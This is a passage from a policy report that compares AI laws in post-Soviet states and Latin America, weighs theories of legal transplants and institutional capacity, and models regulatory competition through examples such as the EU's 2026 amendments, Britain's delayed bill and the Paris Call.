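Since the cabinet sets the requirements, it can update them without going back to parliament. But the Code protects people only once those requirements exist and someone enforces them. In April 2026 the president transferred the digital ministry's responsibilities, including AI policy, to his own administrative office. The officials who now have to apply the Code were still waiting for rules on their departments in June, when the bank published its review.

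Belarus has no AI law of its own, although a Belarusian institute wrote the model law. The parliamentary assembly of the Collective Security Treaty Organization, the Russian-led regional security alliance, also issues recommendations on AI. According to the assembly, Belarus's information law has no provisions specifically on AI, but companies in the country's High-Tech Park can work on AI under a special legal regime. The Eurasian Development Bank considers the lack of an AI law a risk for the country's projects. In December 2025 the Belarusian government approved ten AI pilots, five of them in medicine.

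Russia's rules are scattered across its personal data law, experimental legal regimes, technical standards and strategy documents. In 2026 the digital ministry published a draft framework law for consultation. It would require labels on AI-generated photos, video and audio, and set stricter rules for systems with a greater effect on people and society. The government is also introducing official categories of "sovereign" and "national" AI models, whose developers will need certificates from two security agencies. Certification may improve protection against hacking, but it does not necessarily include tests for dangerous capabilities.

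Russia's neighbours can copy its AI definitions, standards and strategies, but it does not yet have a general AI law for them to copy. Khamidullina and Greshnikov describe Kazakhstan's law as the first of its kind in the Eurasian Economic Union, a trade bloc that includes both countries. If Russia goes ahead with its framework law, its drafters will be able to borrow from Kazakhstan's.

### Ukraine and Moldova

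Ukraine and Moldova are candidates for EU membership and opened accession talks in June 2024. Neither had an AI law then, but both have to align with the whole EU AI Act to join.

An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, so the AI Act will bind companies in both countries from the day those countries join, even if their parliaments never copy it. Candidates can align their laws before then, but the obligation has no fixed date because nobody knows when they will join. Aligning early would protect people sooner, but a national law could fall behind as the EU amends the Act. After accession, amendments would apply automatically.

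Ukraine has prepared for an AI law but has not yet passed one. Its Ministry of Digital Transformation has a Roadmap and a White Paper on AI, and has published an expanded glossary so that engineers and lawyers use the same terms. This approach gives companies time to prepare, but the White Paper and glossary don't require anyone to test a system.

Moldova signed the Council of Europe's treaty on AI in September 2024, on the day it opened for signature. The treaty requires its parties to assess AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but leaves them much more freedom than the EU AI Act does. Signing binds a country to little until it ratifies the treaty.

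### The South Caucasus

Armenia has no general AI law. In April 2026 its parliament required broadcasters and other audiovisual services to label content that AI has created or substantially changed. The Eurasian Development Bank reports that Armenia looks to EU standards, particularly the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. This suggests that Armenia is generally following the EU's direction, but it doesn't show that Armenia copied a specific clause.

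Georgia signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty on the same day as Moldova, but its government announced in November 2024 that it would not pursue EU accession talks until 2028. Azerbaijani experts commented on the CIS model law, but Azerbaijan's parliament was not among the seven that reported on their use of model laws.

### What best predicts a state's source?

Language and a shared drafting tradition seem to predict the vocabulary of a country's AI rules, but they don't determine the rest of the content. Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan both define AI in Russian terms, even though they chose quite different kinds of law. Many lawyers in Ukraine and Moldova also read Russian and trained in a legal system with Soviet roots, yet both countries have committed to EU rules.

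Post-Soviet states that are trying to join the EU are the most likely to commit to the whole EU AI Act, but their people don't necessarily get any protection sooner. Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan already have binding AI rules, while Ukraine, an EU candidate, is still preparing a law.

Trade explains less about whose AI rules post-Soviet states copy. China is one of the largest trading partners of Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan, but little in their AI rules is distinctively Chinese. Armenia trades heavily with Russia but looks to the EU for its AI rules.

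Political alignment is hard to separate from the other explanations, as Uzbekistan shows. President of Uzbekistan's *Priority tasks defined for the development of the artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2026) mentions a supercomputer with technology from the American company NVIDIA and membership of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed. The same government defines AI in words that probably came from Russia. Even the draft CIS model law, where alignment with Moscow would be most likely to keep EU ideas out, contained the EU's risk groups.

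A simpler explanation is that drafters borrow each part from whoever has already written it. Russia published a definition in 2019, before the EU had proposed its Act, but had no general AI law with duties to copy. The EU had a detailed list of bans and high-risk uses. A drafter in Kazakhstan or Belarus could therefore take the definition from Russia and the safeguards from the EU. This explanation is tentative because there are so few countries to compare. If it is right, more Russian duties should appear in the region's laws once Russia has passed a law that contains them.

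### Recurring and missing safety provisions

Four kinds of protection recur across the region. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Russia's draft distinguish riskier systems from others, as the draft CIS model law did. Kazakhstan and Armenia require labels on some AI content, and Russia plans to. Uzbekistan and Russia restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, while Kazakhstan requires consent for many of them. Several countries also rely on personal data law to limit AI. Bans on uses such as social scoring are rarer, and among these states only Kazakhstan is known to have an AI law that lists banned uses.

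The main gaps concern dangerous capabilities and accidents. None of the national rules described here requires the developer of a highly capable model to test whether the model could help someone build a weapon, to protect the model specifically against theft, or to report a serious incident to an AI authority. Kyrgyzstan's cabinet could add some of these duties by decree. The 2023 CIS model law on digital health care comes closest to incident reporting, because it requires a public authority to record unwanted responses from medical AI and any danger to patients.

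BelTA's *Sergeyenko* (2025) reports that the CIS assembly is also drafting a model law against the use of AI and robots for terrorism and extremism, and that the security alliance's parliamentary assembly plans its own model laws on AI. The CIS draft's title suggests that it focuses on people who misuse AI and would do little to regulate the companies that develop it.

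## Do borrowed rules work without the institutions they were written for?

The EU built its AI Act on the standards bodies, testing laboratories and market inspectors that already oversaw the safety of toys, lifts and medical devices. A parliament that borrows the Act's text has to find or build its own equivalents. Legal scholars have disagreed for 50 years about how much this matters.

### The dispute over legal transplants

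In *Legal Transplants*, Watson (1974) rejected the long-held view that a society and its laws are closely connected. His main evidence was Roman law, which still shapes private law in countries that have little in common with ancient Rome. He later wrote that countries borrow law because it is there and because borrowing is "much easier than thinking." Bakardjieva Engelbrekt, in *Legal and Economic Discourses on Legal Transplants*, explains that Watson saw lawyers as the main borrowers, who would rather cite a respected foreign rule than claim to have invented one, and who can use the rule without knowing why anyone first adopted it.

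Otto Kahn-Freund, a labour lawyer, took a middle position. He placed legal rules on a scale from those that transfer easily, like a carburettor moved from one car to another, to those a new country may reject, as a body may reject a transplanted kidney. He expected trouble mainly with rules that affect the balance of power between organised interests, as labour law does.

In *A Impossibilidade de “Transplantes Jurídicos”*, the Portuguese version of a 1997 article, Legrand accepts that ideas and wording move between countries, but denies that they ever become established in a new country unchanged. He argues that a rule includes the meaning that local judges and officials give it, and that because this meaning doesn't transfer, the borrowing country gets only a "meaningless form of words".

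Teubner (1998) argues in *Legal Irritants* that the word "transplant" is misleading. His example is an EU consumer directive that brought the continental principle of good faith into British contract law. He calls such a foreign rule an irritant because it sets off a series of unexpected changes in the rule itself, the law around it, and the parts of society that the law regulates.

These theories lead to different expectations for a country that copies the EU's high-risk rules:

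- **Watson:** Parliament passes the rules without much difficulty, and local lawyers soon argue from them, however different the country is from the EU.
- **Legrand:** Officials and judges read terms such as "human oversight" in their own way, so the same words produce different decisions.
- **Teubner:** The rules have effects that nobody planned. For example, a duty to assess risks might create a trade in ready-made assessments, or give a ministry a new way to favour some companies.

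Watson and Legrand partly address different questions. Watson mostly explains where legal texts come from, and a text can spread widely without protecting anyone. Legrand's claim is hard to test, because any difference in how two countries apply a rule confirms it. Kahn-Freund's scale is more useful for AI laws, because it applies to one provision at a time. A duty to label AI-generated video is close to the carburettor, since anyone can see whether a company obeys it. Rules for high-risk systems are closer to the kidney, because they depend on people who can test software and officials who can judge the tests. Teubner would add that even the simple parts change when they are borrowed. Kazakhstan borrowed the idea of risk levels but lets owners classify their own systems by the consequences of a breakdown.

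### A test on 49 countries

In *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect*, Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard (2001) tested whether the way a country received its law affects how well its legal institutions work. They compared 49 countries, none of them formerly socialist. Ten, including France, Germany, Britain and the United States, had developed their formal legal order largely by themselves. The other 39 had received theirs from abroad, mostly in the 19th century.

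The researchers called a borrowing country *receptive* if it met at least one of two conditions:

- **Adaptation:** The country changed the foreign law to fit local conditions, or at least made an informed choice between alternatives. Japan worked through French and German models for decades before it adopted codes that left room for local custom.
- **Familiarity:** The population already knew the basic principles, either from a shared legal history or because settlers had brought the law with them, as in Australia.

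Eleven countries passed and 28 did not. Colombia is the clearest failure. It copied Spain's commercial code of 1829 almost blindly, but dropped the rule, then common in Europe, that new corporations need state approval. It adopted the rule from a Chilean model at the end of the century, after most other countries had relaxed it. The legislative records contain no explanation for either change.

To measure how well legal institutions worked, Berkowitz and colleagues combined five ratings from 1980–95: the efficiency of the courts, the rule of law, the absence of corruption, and low risks that the government would seize property or break contracts. The resulting "legality" scores ran from 8.5 to 21.9. Their estimate was roughly:

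legality = 16.7 − 3.0 (if an unreceptive borrower) − 2.1 (if its law is of French origin) + 4.3 (if a member of the OECD)

Chile, which was then outside the OECD and was a receptive borrower of French-style law, has a predicted score of 14.6. Peru and Colombia, which were unreceptive borrowers, each have a predicted score of 11.6. The three-point gap is fairly large, at 70% of a standard deviation. Receptive borrowers did about as well as the countries that had developed their own law.

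Berkowitz and colleagues found no significant difference between receptive and unreceptive borrowing countries in the protection their statutes gave to shareholders and creditors. The two groups differed in how well their courts and officials worked. The researchers estimated that if Colombia had been receptive, better legal institutions alone would have raised its 1994 income per person from $1,400 to about $3,785.

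That last figure deserves little trust, because receptive countries differed from the rest in other ways. By 1994, 18 of the 21 receptive and self-developed countries belonged to the OECD, compared with 4 of the 28 unreceptive ones. With so much overlap, the model can't cleanly separate the effect of a bad transplant from the effects of everything else that keeps a country out of the OECD. The result still held when the researchers recoded doubtful cases such as Mexico and Spain, and when they used different ratings from 1997–98.

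The coding is a yes-or-no judgement about events more than a century old. It counts a country as receptive if it adapted the foreign law or if its population was already familiar with it, but a parliament today can control only the adaptation. Six of the 11 receptive countries adapted their law, and two of those, Italy and the Netherlands, were also familiar with it, so the case for adaptation alone rests on Argentina, Chile, Israel and Japan. Singapore and Hong Kong count as unreceptive but became known for effective courts, so a country can recover from a bad start.

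The study also concerns whole legal systems, so its findings may not apply to a single statute on AI. It supports the modest conclusion that countries with similar laws on paper can have very different law in practice, and that copying without thought is a bad sign. Berkowitz and colleagues cautiously advise governments to borrow from countries with a similar legal heritage, or to spend heavily on legal information and training before they adopt the law.

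### Company law after communism

*Patterns of Legal Change* (Pistor, 2000) covers countries missing from that test. Pistor coded the legal rights of shareholders and creditors in 24 formerly socialist countries, including 13 former Soviet republics, from 1990 to 1998. The written rules became much more alike, mainly because foreign aid programmes supplied new laws and countries that wanted to join the EU had to match its rules. Legal traditions from before socialism explained little of the pattern. New laws also tended to follow economic change rather than start it.

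*Law and Finance in Transition Economies* (Pistor, Raiser and Gelfer, 2000) examined whether the new laws helped companies raise outside finance. Written protections for investors had improved substantially, but the effectiveness of legal institutions affected outside finance much more. Russia had imported the most sophisticated company law in the region, according to Berkowitz and colleagues, but its companies kept violating shareholders' rights.

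AI rules may depend on public institutions even more than company law does. A shareholder usually knows when a company has withheld a dividend, and the lost money is a reason to sue. But a job applicant often doesn't know that a program rejected their application. If nobody complains, only an inspector can discover a breach of the rules.

### Agencies that look like working ones

Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock study why governments fail to carry out their own policies. They use the term *isomorphic mimicry* for a trap that borrowers can fall into, in which an organisation copies the outward form of a successful one elsewhere without doing its job. They compare this to harmless snakes that have evolved to look like venomous ones.

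Mimicry persists because outsiders can see form more easily than function. A donor, an investor or the compiler of an index can check within minutes that a country has an AI law, an authority and a strategy. Finding out whether the authority has ever caught a dangerous system takes months. A government therefore gets most of the credit once these exist, and officials gain little from doing the harder work of making them function. Andrews and his colleagues also warn against giving a weak agency a demanding task too early. Its staff can't do the work, so they learn to look as if they are doing it, and the agency may end up less capable than before.

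A 2007 study of driving licences in Delhi by Marianne Bertrand and three other economists shows how a rule can fail when it isn't enforced. The licensing office had a compulsory driving test, but roughly seven in ten people who got a licence had never taken it, often because they had paid an agent to arrange things. When the researchers tested the new licence holders, about six in ten could not drive properly. Officials could not have detected this problem by counting the licences issued.

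A certificate for an AI system could be just as meaningless, and the buyer would find that harder to notice. How often an authority refuses applications is one useful sign of whether it checks them. If it approves every one, the applicants may all be excellent, but more probably nobody is reading the files.

### Privacy laws and banking rules

The legal scholar Graham Greenleaf counted 162 countries with data privacy laws by early 2023, many of them with principles drawn from European law. The European Commission has recognised fewer than 20 countries and territories as protecting data adequately, which requires, among other things, an effective independent supervisor. The gap between these numbers overstates how many countries lack effective supervision, because a government usually has to seek recognition, and the process is slow and partly political. But long delays in setting up supervisors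 were common. Cape Verde passed a privacy law in 2001 and appointed its data protection authority in 2015. South Africa's parliament passed a law in 2013, and companies did not have to comply fully until July 2021.

Borrowed banking rules failed more often because supervisors didn't enforce them than because there was no supervisor. The Basel rules, which central banks and supervisors negotiate in Switzerland, require banks to hold a minimum of their own capital against their loans, so that shareholders bear the first losses. The political scientist Andrew Walter studied how Indonesia, Malaysia, South Korea and Thailand adopted international financial standards after the Asian crisis of 1997. He called it *mock compliance* when a government adopted a standard but banks, companies or supervisors carried on much as before. He expected this where real compliance was expensive for powerful local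 firms and hard for outsiders to check.

Japan had a similar problem even though it had enough skilled officials. Its banks reported enough capital in the early 2000s partly because supervisors let them count as capital the tax savings they hoped to make in future years. In May 2003 the auditors of Resona, one of the largest banks, accepted fewer of these savings than the bank had claimed. Resona's capital ratio fell to about 2%, half of the 4% the law required of domestic banks, and the government had to put in almost 2 trillion yen.

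Japan's supervisors could do their job but had reasons to avoid the result. Berkowitz and colleagues class Japan as a receptive country, so its careful adaptation of borrowed rules in the 19th century didn't prevent this problem. The same conditions exist for AI. Thorough testing is expensive, outsiders can rarely check it, and in several countries the ministry that supervises AI companies also wants them to grow.

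### Peru and Colombia

Peru passed its first AI law, Law 31814, in July 2023. The law is short and mostly promotes the use of AI. The government issued the detailed regulation in September 2025. It bans some uses, lists others, including hiring and credit scoring, as high-risk, and requires transparency and human oversight. Duties start at different times in different sectors. The digital secretariat in the prime minister's office both promotes and supervises AI, and relies largely on existing authorities, such as the consumer and data protection agencies, to punish breaches.

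CEPA counted 17 further bills in Peru, but it also cites analysts who warn that the country lacks the "oversight muscle" to keep the promises in its laws. CEPA gives no figures for staff, budgets or inspections, so the warning is informed opinion rather than measurement. The first test will come when the duties apply to banks and hospitals and someone has to check compliance.

Colombia is at an earlier stage, with Bill 025 of 2026 before its House of Representatives in August. *Colombia is Preparing a Poor Copy of the EU's AI Act* (Arias Rivera, 2026) describes the bill's duties for developers, providers and users of AI systems that could significantly affect people's rights. They would have to assess risks and impacts, be transparent, arrange human oversight and monitor the systems, or face sanctions. The science ministry would become the national AI authority. It could update the list of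 high-risk uses after a public consultation, and issue binding recommendations on how risky a system is.

Arias Rivera accepts that Colombia needs rules, but objects that the bill does not say clearly who would do the work or how it would be funded. He also worries about a ministry deciding which systems carry heavier duties, and wants parliament to set clear criteria that courts can review. As in Vietnam, though, leaving the list to the executive makes it easier to keep up to date. The party whose members introduced the bill lost control of the government weeks later, so a new administration with its own priorities would have to find the staff.

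His strongest objection concerns small companies. A Colombian firm may build its product on a foreign model without seeing the training data, test results or internal safeguards. If the law requires the firm to explain and assess the system, it has to report on things it can't examine, while the foreign developer doesn't have to change anything. Small firms in Europe are in the same position, but the EU Act puts most of the documentation duties on the provider of a high-risk system. A country that copies the Act without clearly separating providers from users loses this protection for its small firms.

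### What a high-risk regime needs

Four things have to exist before rules on high-risk AI can work as their drafters intended. The table compares the EU with the two Latin American countries.

| Requirement | EU in December 2026 | Peru and Colombia |
|---|---|---|
| People who can assess a system | Providers will assess most Annex III systems themselves; outside bodies check many regulated products | Arias Rivera finds it unclear who would carry out Colombia's bill |
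| Technical standards that say what counts as good enough | One harmonised standard, on quality management | They can adopt international standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI, which sets no accuracy or bias limits for a particular system |
| A regulator with staff and powers | The AI Office is working, but the EU delayed its high-risk rules partly because national authorities were not ready | Peru has a digital secretariat with other tasks; Colombia would use its science ministry |
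| The developer's documents | Providers must keep them and show them to authorities, from December 2027 for most listed uses | Local firms often have no access to them |

The EU column shows that much of the European system does not exist yet. This weakens the usual criticism of borrowers, which compares Colombia with the EU as if the European system already worked. The EU has the money and experience to finish its system, and Colombia may not have enough of either to finish its own. But until the EU finishes, borrowers can't copy the missing standards from anyone.

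Some provisions need little institutional support to enforce. An inspector can open a chatbot to see whether it identifies itself as a machine, and can visit schools to enforce a ban on emotion recognition there. But to check whether a hiring program is biased, an inspector needs test data, a statistical method, an agreed limit and access to the system. A country with few specialists could therefore start with bans and labelling rules, and apply the high-risk duties first to a handful of large banks, hospitals and ministries.

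### When the law comes first

Supporters of early legislation reply that institutions rarely appear before anyone needs them, and that few governments will pay AI inspectors who have nothing to inspect. In their view, the law creates the posts, the budget line and the demand for training, and the agency becomes competent by handling cases.

When President Michel Temer signed Brazil's privacy law in August 2018, for example, he vetoed the part that created a regulator, then set one up by a separate measure in December. The regulator began work in November 2020 and issued its first fine in July 2023, of 14,400 reais (about $3,000), against a small telemarketing company. A year later it ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' posts to train AI models, and threatened a fine of 50,000 reais a day. Meta stopped, and the regulator lifted the order in August 2024 after the company agreed to inform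 users better and make it easier for them to object.

In six years, Brazil went from having a law without a regulator to having a regulator that could change what a large foreign company did. Berkowitz and colleagues class Brazil as unreceptive, so a country's classification doesn't determine how well a later law works there. But Brazil had prosecutors and consumer agencies that already took on privacy cases, and a market of more than 200 million people. Cape Verde took the same approach and went 14 years without a regulator.

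Bank lending provides broader evidence. *How Law Affects Lending* (Haselmann, Pistor and Vig, 2005) followed individual banks in 12 countries of Central and Eastern Europe as parliaments strengthened creditors' rights. Lending rose after the laws changed. Laws on collateral, which let a lender claim a particular asset if the borrower doesn't pay, mattered more than bankruptcy laws. Banks new to the market, especially foreign-owned ones, responded most strongly.

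This partly conflicts with the finding that written law mattered little for outside finance. Both findings may hold because a collateral rule requires less of the state than a bankruptcy does, and because foreign banks arrived with staff who already knew how to use such rules. A law can come before the institutions that support it if somebody is ready to use it and has a reason to. For AI, that could be a union that challenges hiring software, or a bank whose foreign parent already tests its credit models. Most of the people whom high-risk rules protect are not organised in this way.

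### Enforcing rules against a foreign developer

A small state has few direct ways to pressure a company that trains its models abroad. It can fine the company, but if the company has no office, bank account or staff in the country, collecting the money depends on foreign courts. It can require the developer to appoint a local representative, as the EU does for foreign providers of high-risk systems and general-purpose models, but a developer that earns little in the country may prefer to leave. The state can also order internet providers to block a service, which hurts local users and doesn't stop people who know how to get around the block. If the developer has released the model for download, copies will keep running on local computers whatever the developer does.

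The state has more power over the organisations that use the model. It can forbid banks and hospitals from buying a high-risk system without test results and documentation, and write the same condition into its own contracts. The supplier must then provide the documents or lose the sale. This works best if many buyers ask for the same documents, so neighbouring countries would gain from agreeing on one list of requirements. Complying also costs the supplier less if the documents already exist. Once the EU's high-risk rules apply, companies that sell hiring or credit software there will have them, and a Peruvian bank could ask for a copy.

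## Does comparison with rivals lower safety standards or raise them?

A government that compares its AI rules with a rival's may worry that strict rules will drive investment away. CEPA's Anda Bologa argues that if the EU alone is strict, capital and talent may move to more permissive markets. Economists call the feared result a race to the bottom, in which governments keep lowering their standards to attract or keep companies. The opposite, in which governments keep raising their standards, is a race to the top.

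### A two-state example

Two states of equal size, A and B, each choose strict or lax rules for AI companies. Strict rules make a state's own people safer, which is worth 4 to its government. If only one state is strict, investment worth 6 moves from it to the other state.

| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A is strict** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets −2, B gets 6 |
| **A is lax** | A gets 6, B gets −2 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

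If B is strict, A gets 4 by being strict too and 6 by being lax. If B is lax, A gets −2 by being strict (4 in safety minus 6 in investment) and 0 by being lax. So A does better by being lax whatever B does, and B is in the same position. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both end up with 0 although each would have had 4 if both had been strict.

Now suppose companies already have to follow the strict rule to sell in a large market. They gain little by moving to a lax state, so a state loses only 1 by being strict alone. If B is strict, A gets 4 by being strict and 1 by being lax. If B is lax, A gets 3 by being strict and 0 by being lax. A now does better by being strict in both cases.

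Strict rules are a government's best choice when the safety gain, *s*, exceeds the investment loss, *k*. In practice, a government acts on its estimates of both, so a company can weaken a law by threatening to leave, even if it would have stayed.

The example leaves out a lot, including the Brussels effect. If companies follow the large market's rule everywhere, A's people are already safer without a law of their own, so A gains less than 4 by passing one and may choose not to.

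Harm that crosses borders is a more serious omission. Attackers anywhere can use a model trained in A, so much of the benefit of A's rules may go to people in B. Suppose that each state's strict rules are worth 0.5 to its own people and 3.5 to the other state's. Even if a state that is strict alone loses only 1 in investment, it gains only 0.5, so each state again does better by being lax, although both would get 4 if both were strict.

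Governments can also revise their rules, but the example has them choose only once. Suppose instead that they choose repeatedly, and each state will turn lax for good as soon as the other does. With the original example's payoffs, a state that turns lax gets 6 once and nothing afterwards, while a state that stays strict keeps getting 4. Staying strict is worthwhile if a government values each round at least a third as much as the one before. But the threat of turning lax works only if each government can tell whether the other enforces its rules, and the mock compliance that Andrew Walter found in banking is hard to see from abroad.

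### What happened to environmental rules

The best evidence comes from environmental law, where people have feared a race to the bottom for decades. The political scientist David Vogel argued in his 1995 book *Trading Up* that trade can also raise standards, which he called the *California effect*. In his best-known case, car exhaust, American federal law let California set stricter limits than the rest of the country, and carmakers built cleaner cars to sell there. Other states followed, and in 1990 Congress raised the national standards to match California's.

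Exhaust limits are a product standard, which applies to everything sold in a market, wherever it was made. A process standard, such as a limit on smoke from a steelworks, applies to how a company makes something. A strict country can keep out cars that exceed its exhaust limits, but it usually admits steel from foreign plants that exceed its smoke limits. Theories of regulatory competition therefore predict that process standards will fall more often than product standards.

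*Environmental Policy Convergence* (Holzinger, Knill and Sommerer, 2008) tested these expectations on 24 industrialised countries, 21 of them European. In questionnaires, national experts reported whether their country had each of 40 environmental policies in 1970, 1980, 1990 and 2000. For about half of the policies, they also gave the exact limit or rate. On average, 11% of the countries had a given policy in 1970 and 78% had it in 2000. The rules also became much stricter.

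The researchers then compared the countries in all 276 possible pairs. Pairs that traded heavily did not clearly become alike faster, as they should have if competition had driven the changes. Countries became more alike if they belonged to the EU, joined the same international bodies with binding rules, or had long belonged to bodies where officials exchange information.

Limits on heavy metals in factories' waste water show how standards could rise without competition. Governments tightened these limits, and Hungary copied Germany's, even though a race to the bottom seemed likely because the limits are process standards and no international rule required them. Other countries also didn't wait for the largest economy to act. The United States had adopted 13 of the 40 policies by 1980 and 17 by 2000, while Denmark went from 13 to 39.

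Competition may have mattered more than the trade result suggests. Holzinger and colleagues think governments may have foreseen a race to the bottom and agreed on common rules to prevent it. Using data up to 2005, Holzinger and Sommerer (2011) again found a race to the top, and found that governments sought international harmonisation when competition was imminent. If governments did agree on rules for this reason, the environmental record is partly evidence that agreements work, and is a weaker guide to what governments would do without them.

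The 2008 study also measured laws, not their enforcement. A government could pass strict limits to protect its reputation and then help its industry by ignoring breaches. The result also may not apply to other fields. Holzinger and colleagues cite research that found competition was the main reason market-friendly tax policies spread.

### Why AI may differ

Environmental policy started from almost nothing in 1970, so the number of rules could hardly fall. AI regulation also started from almost nothing, so the growing number of AI laws is weak evidence of a race to the top.

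AI rules also include both product and process standards. A duty to label a chatbot is a product standard, like a limit on car exhaust, while a duty to protect a model against theft during training is closer to a process standard, like a limit on pollution from a steelworks. A jurisdiction with a large market can make a process standard a condition of sale by refusing to admit any model whose developer has not complied, but this does not work for a model that the developer uses only inside its own company.

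Voters could see smog and dead fish, but the burdens of an AI law appear long before its benefits, so governments may underestimate *s* and overestimate *k*. Many governments see AI as a contest for power as well as investment. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* describes an American plan to make US AI the global standard and a Chinese aim to lead the field by 2030. A government that thinks falling behind would endanger its security will accept much more risk than one that only fears losing investment.

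### The EU's 2026 amendments

The EU gave both practical and competitive reasons for the amendments that postponed its high-risk rules. In its March 2026 position, the European Parliament wanted time to prepare guidance and technical standards, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. When negotiators reached a deal in May, one of them argued that Europe had to "make it easier to build AI in Europe" to become an "AI continent", the European Parliament reported.

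The competitive argument predates the amendments. In a 2024 report for the Commission, Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, compared Europe's economy unfavourably with those of the United States and China and partly blamed regulation. In September 2025 he called for a pause in the AI Act's high-risk rules. The Elcano Royal Institute sees the amendments as part of a wider drive for deregulation. It also notes that US private investment in AI was nearly $110 billion in 2024, more than five times Europe's total.

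These statements show that lawmakers were thinking about rivals, but not that competition caused the delay. The standards were late, so the EU would have had trouble applying the high-risk rules on time even if every other country had been equally strict. Late standards do not explain the changes unrelated to timing, such as removing overlapping safety rules for machinery. Those changes fit the competitive argument better, though removing a duplicate rule does not necessarily make a machine more dangerous.

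The debate in Parliament was partly about whether to loosen the Act further. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that four groups in the centre and on the right thought the changes did not go far enough. The Greens and the Left saw no need to reopen the Act and said the EU had "yielded to blackmail", but they welcomed the new ban on apps that make fake nude images of real people. The EU added this ban in the same law that delayed other duties, which a simple race to the bottom would not predict.

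### Britain's postponed bill

Since 2024 the British government has said it intends to legislate for the most powerful AI models, but it has not introduced a bill (Heaton 2026, *Parliament says UK AI rules are not fit for purpose*). It has given varying explanations for not doing so.

In February 2025 Britain and the United States both refused to sign the declaration at an AI summit in Paris. A British minister denied that the government was siding with Washington, according to eWeek, and a spokesperson cited concerns about national security and "global governance". Later that month The Guardian, citing unnamed Labour sources, reported that ministers had delayed the AI bill to stay in line with the Trump administration. If those sources are right, this is a clear case of a government holding back because of a rival. The official denial concerned the declaration, not the bill.

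Parliament has become impatient for stronger AI safeguards. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) finds that the government has focused on AI's benefits for growth, although it has taken important steps against some risks, especially those to national security. The committee wants immediate action. Two months later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of compulsory incident reporting and of legal powers to get access to models.

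On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that common international principles should come before further national legislation. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) adds that the government has no timetable for a bill. Meanwhile, its latest budget set aside another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

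It makes sense for a state to wait for others if it expects to lose more by acting alone than it gains in safety. Britain probably would not lose more than it gains, because large developers already have testing and reporting duties in the EU, and a British law with the same duties would probably add little to their costs. Burnham's argument is stronger for duties that go beyond the EU's, particularly because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and Britain would not want to drive its research abroad. But if every government waits for an agreement, their rules all stay lax in the meantime.

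### Canada after its bill lapsed

Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act failed for reasons other than competition. The bill had spent two and a half years in parliament, where critics attacked it as vague, and it lapsed when the session ended in January 2025.

Comparison with rivals mattered more afterwards. The government that won the next election did not revive the bill. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in June 2025 that Canada would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation and more on economic benefits. He mentioned that neither the United States nor China wanted to accept constraints, and said his own priorities for regulation were privacy and data protection. Solomon came close to stating the reasoning in the two-state example openly. But the old bill was also unpopular, which gave the government a good reason not to revive it regardless of what rivals did.

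### Japan and Switzerland

Japan and Switzerland studied the EU's rules and chose lighter ones. A Japanese expert group reviewed foreign legislation before the government drafted its 2025 law. In its summary of the bill, the government justified it by saying that Japan lagged behind in developing and using AI and that many Japanese people were uneasy about the technology. The law mostly addresses the lag, by organising research and support for the industry. According to CEPA, companies in Japan can release a product first and then monitor it.

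Switzerland's government compared several options, including aligning with the EU AI Act, and decided in February 2025 to make limited changes to existing laws instead. CEPA reports that officials want to stay compatible with the EU so that Swiss firms don't suffer, but are wary of adding EU-style requirements.

The Swiss decision does not fit the two-state example well. Switzerland sells heavily to the EU, so many of its AI companies will have to follow EU rules anyway, and a strict Swiss law should cost little. The government may have chosen a lighter law for reasons other than a race with rivals. It may have concluded that a strict law would also add little safety, because exporters would follow the EU rules without it, while firms that sell only at home would face new costs. It may also think that parts of the EU Act are badly designed.

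### Agreements as a common floor

In the original example, an agreement solves the problem if it penalises a lax member by more than 2, the difference between the investment loss and the safety gain. Each state then does better by being strict, whatever the other does. The penalty could be a fine or the loss of access to other members' markets. Members must also be able to find out who has broken the agreement.

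The Council of Europe's AI convention binds the states that ratify it. They must make sure that AI's risks are assessed and reduced, and give people a way to complain. But the convention excludes national defence and lets states exempt national security. For private companies, each state can either apply the convention's own duties or take other measures to address the risks. Members report to one another on what they have done, but face no court or fine for a breach. Two states can therefore both comply while one is much stricter than the other. The convention has still had some effect. CEPA describes the planned changes to Swiss law as a way of putting it into practice.

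The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 deals more directly with frontier models, but isn't legally binding. The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had six governments and ten companies. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, with Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom added, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

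Some of the promises are specific. Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to be able to shut down models under their control, even during training. Governments commit to offer confidential channels for whistleblowers. Other promises are weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the signatories only "recognize the value" of better reporting of serious incidents. They also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, but this adds nothing in a country with no such standards.

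*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it is too weak. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. In terms of the example, the signatories have promised to be fairly strict, but the rivals they worry about most have made no such promise.

The environmental study gives some reason to expect more from such declarations than their wording suggests. Regular contact in international bodies made countries more likely to adopt the same policies, even when no treaty required them to, but it did not bring their exact limits closer together. If AI follows the same pattern, the Paris Call could help spread incident reporting to more countries, but it probably would not lead them to a common threshold for when a model is too dangerous to release.

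Britain's proposed Manchester Compact would include the missing rivals, because Burnham wants the G20, to which both the United States and China belong, to agree on it in November 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
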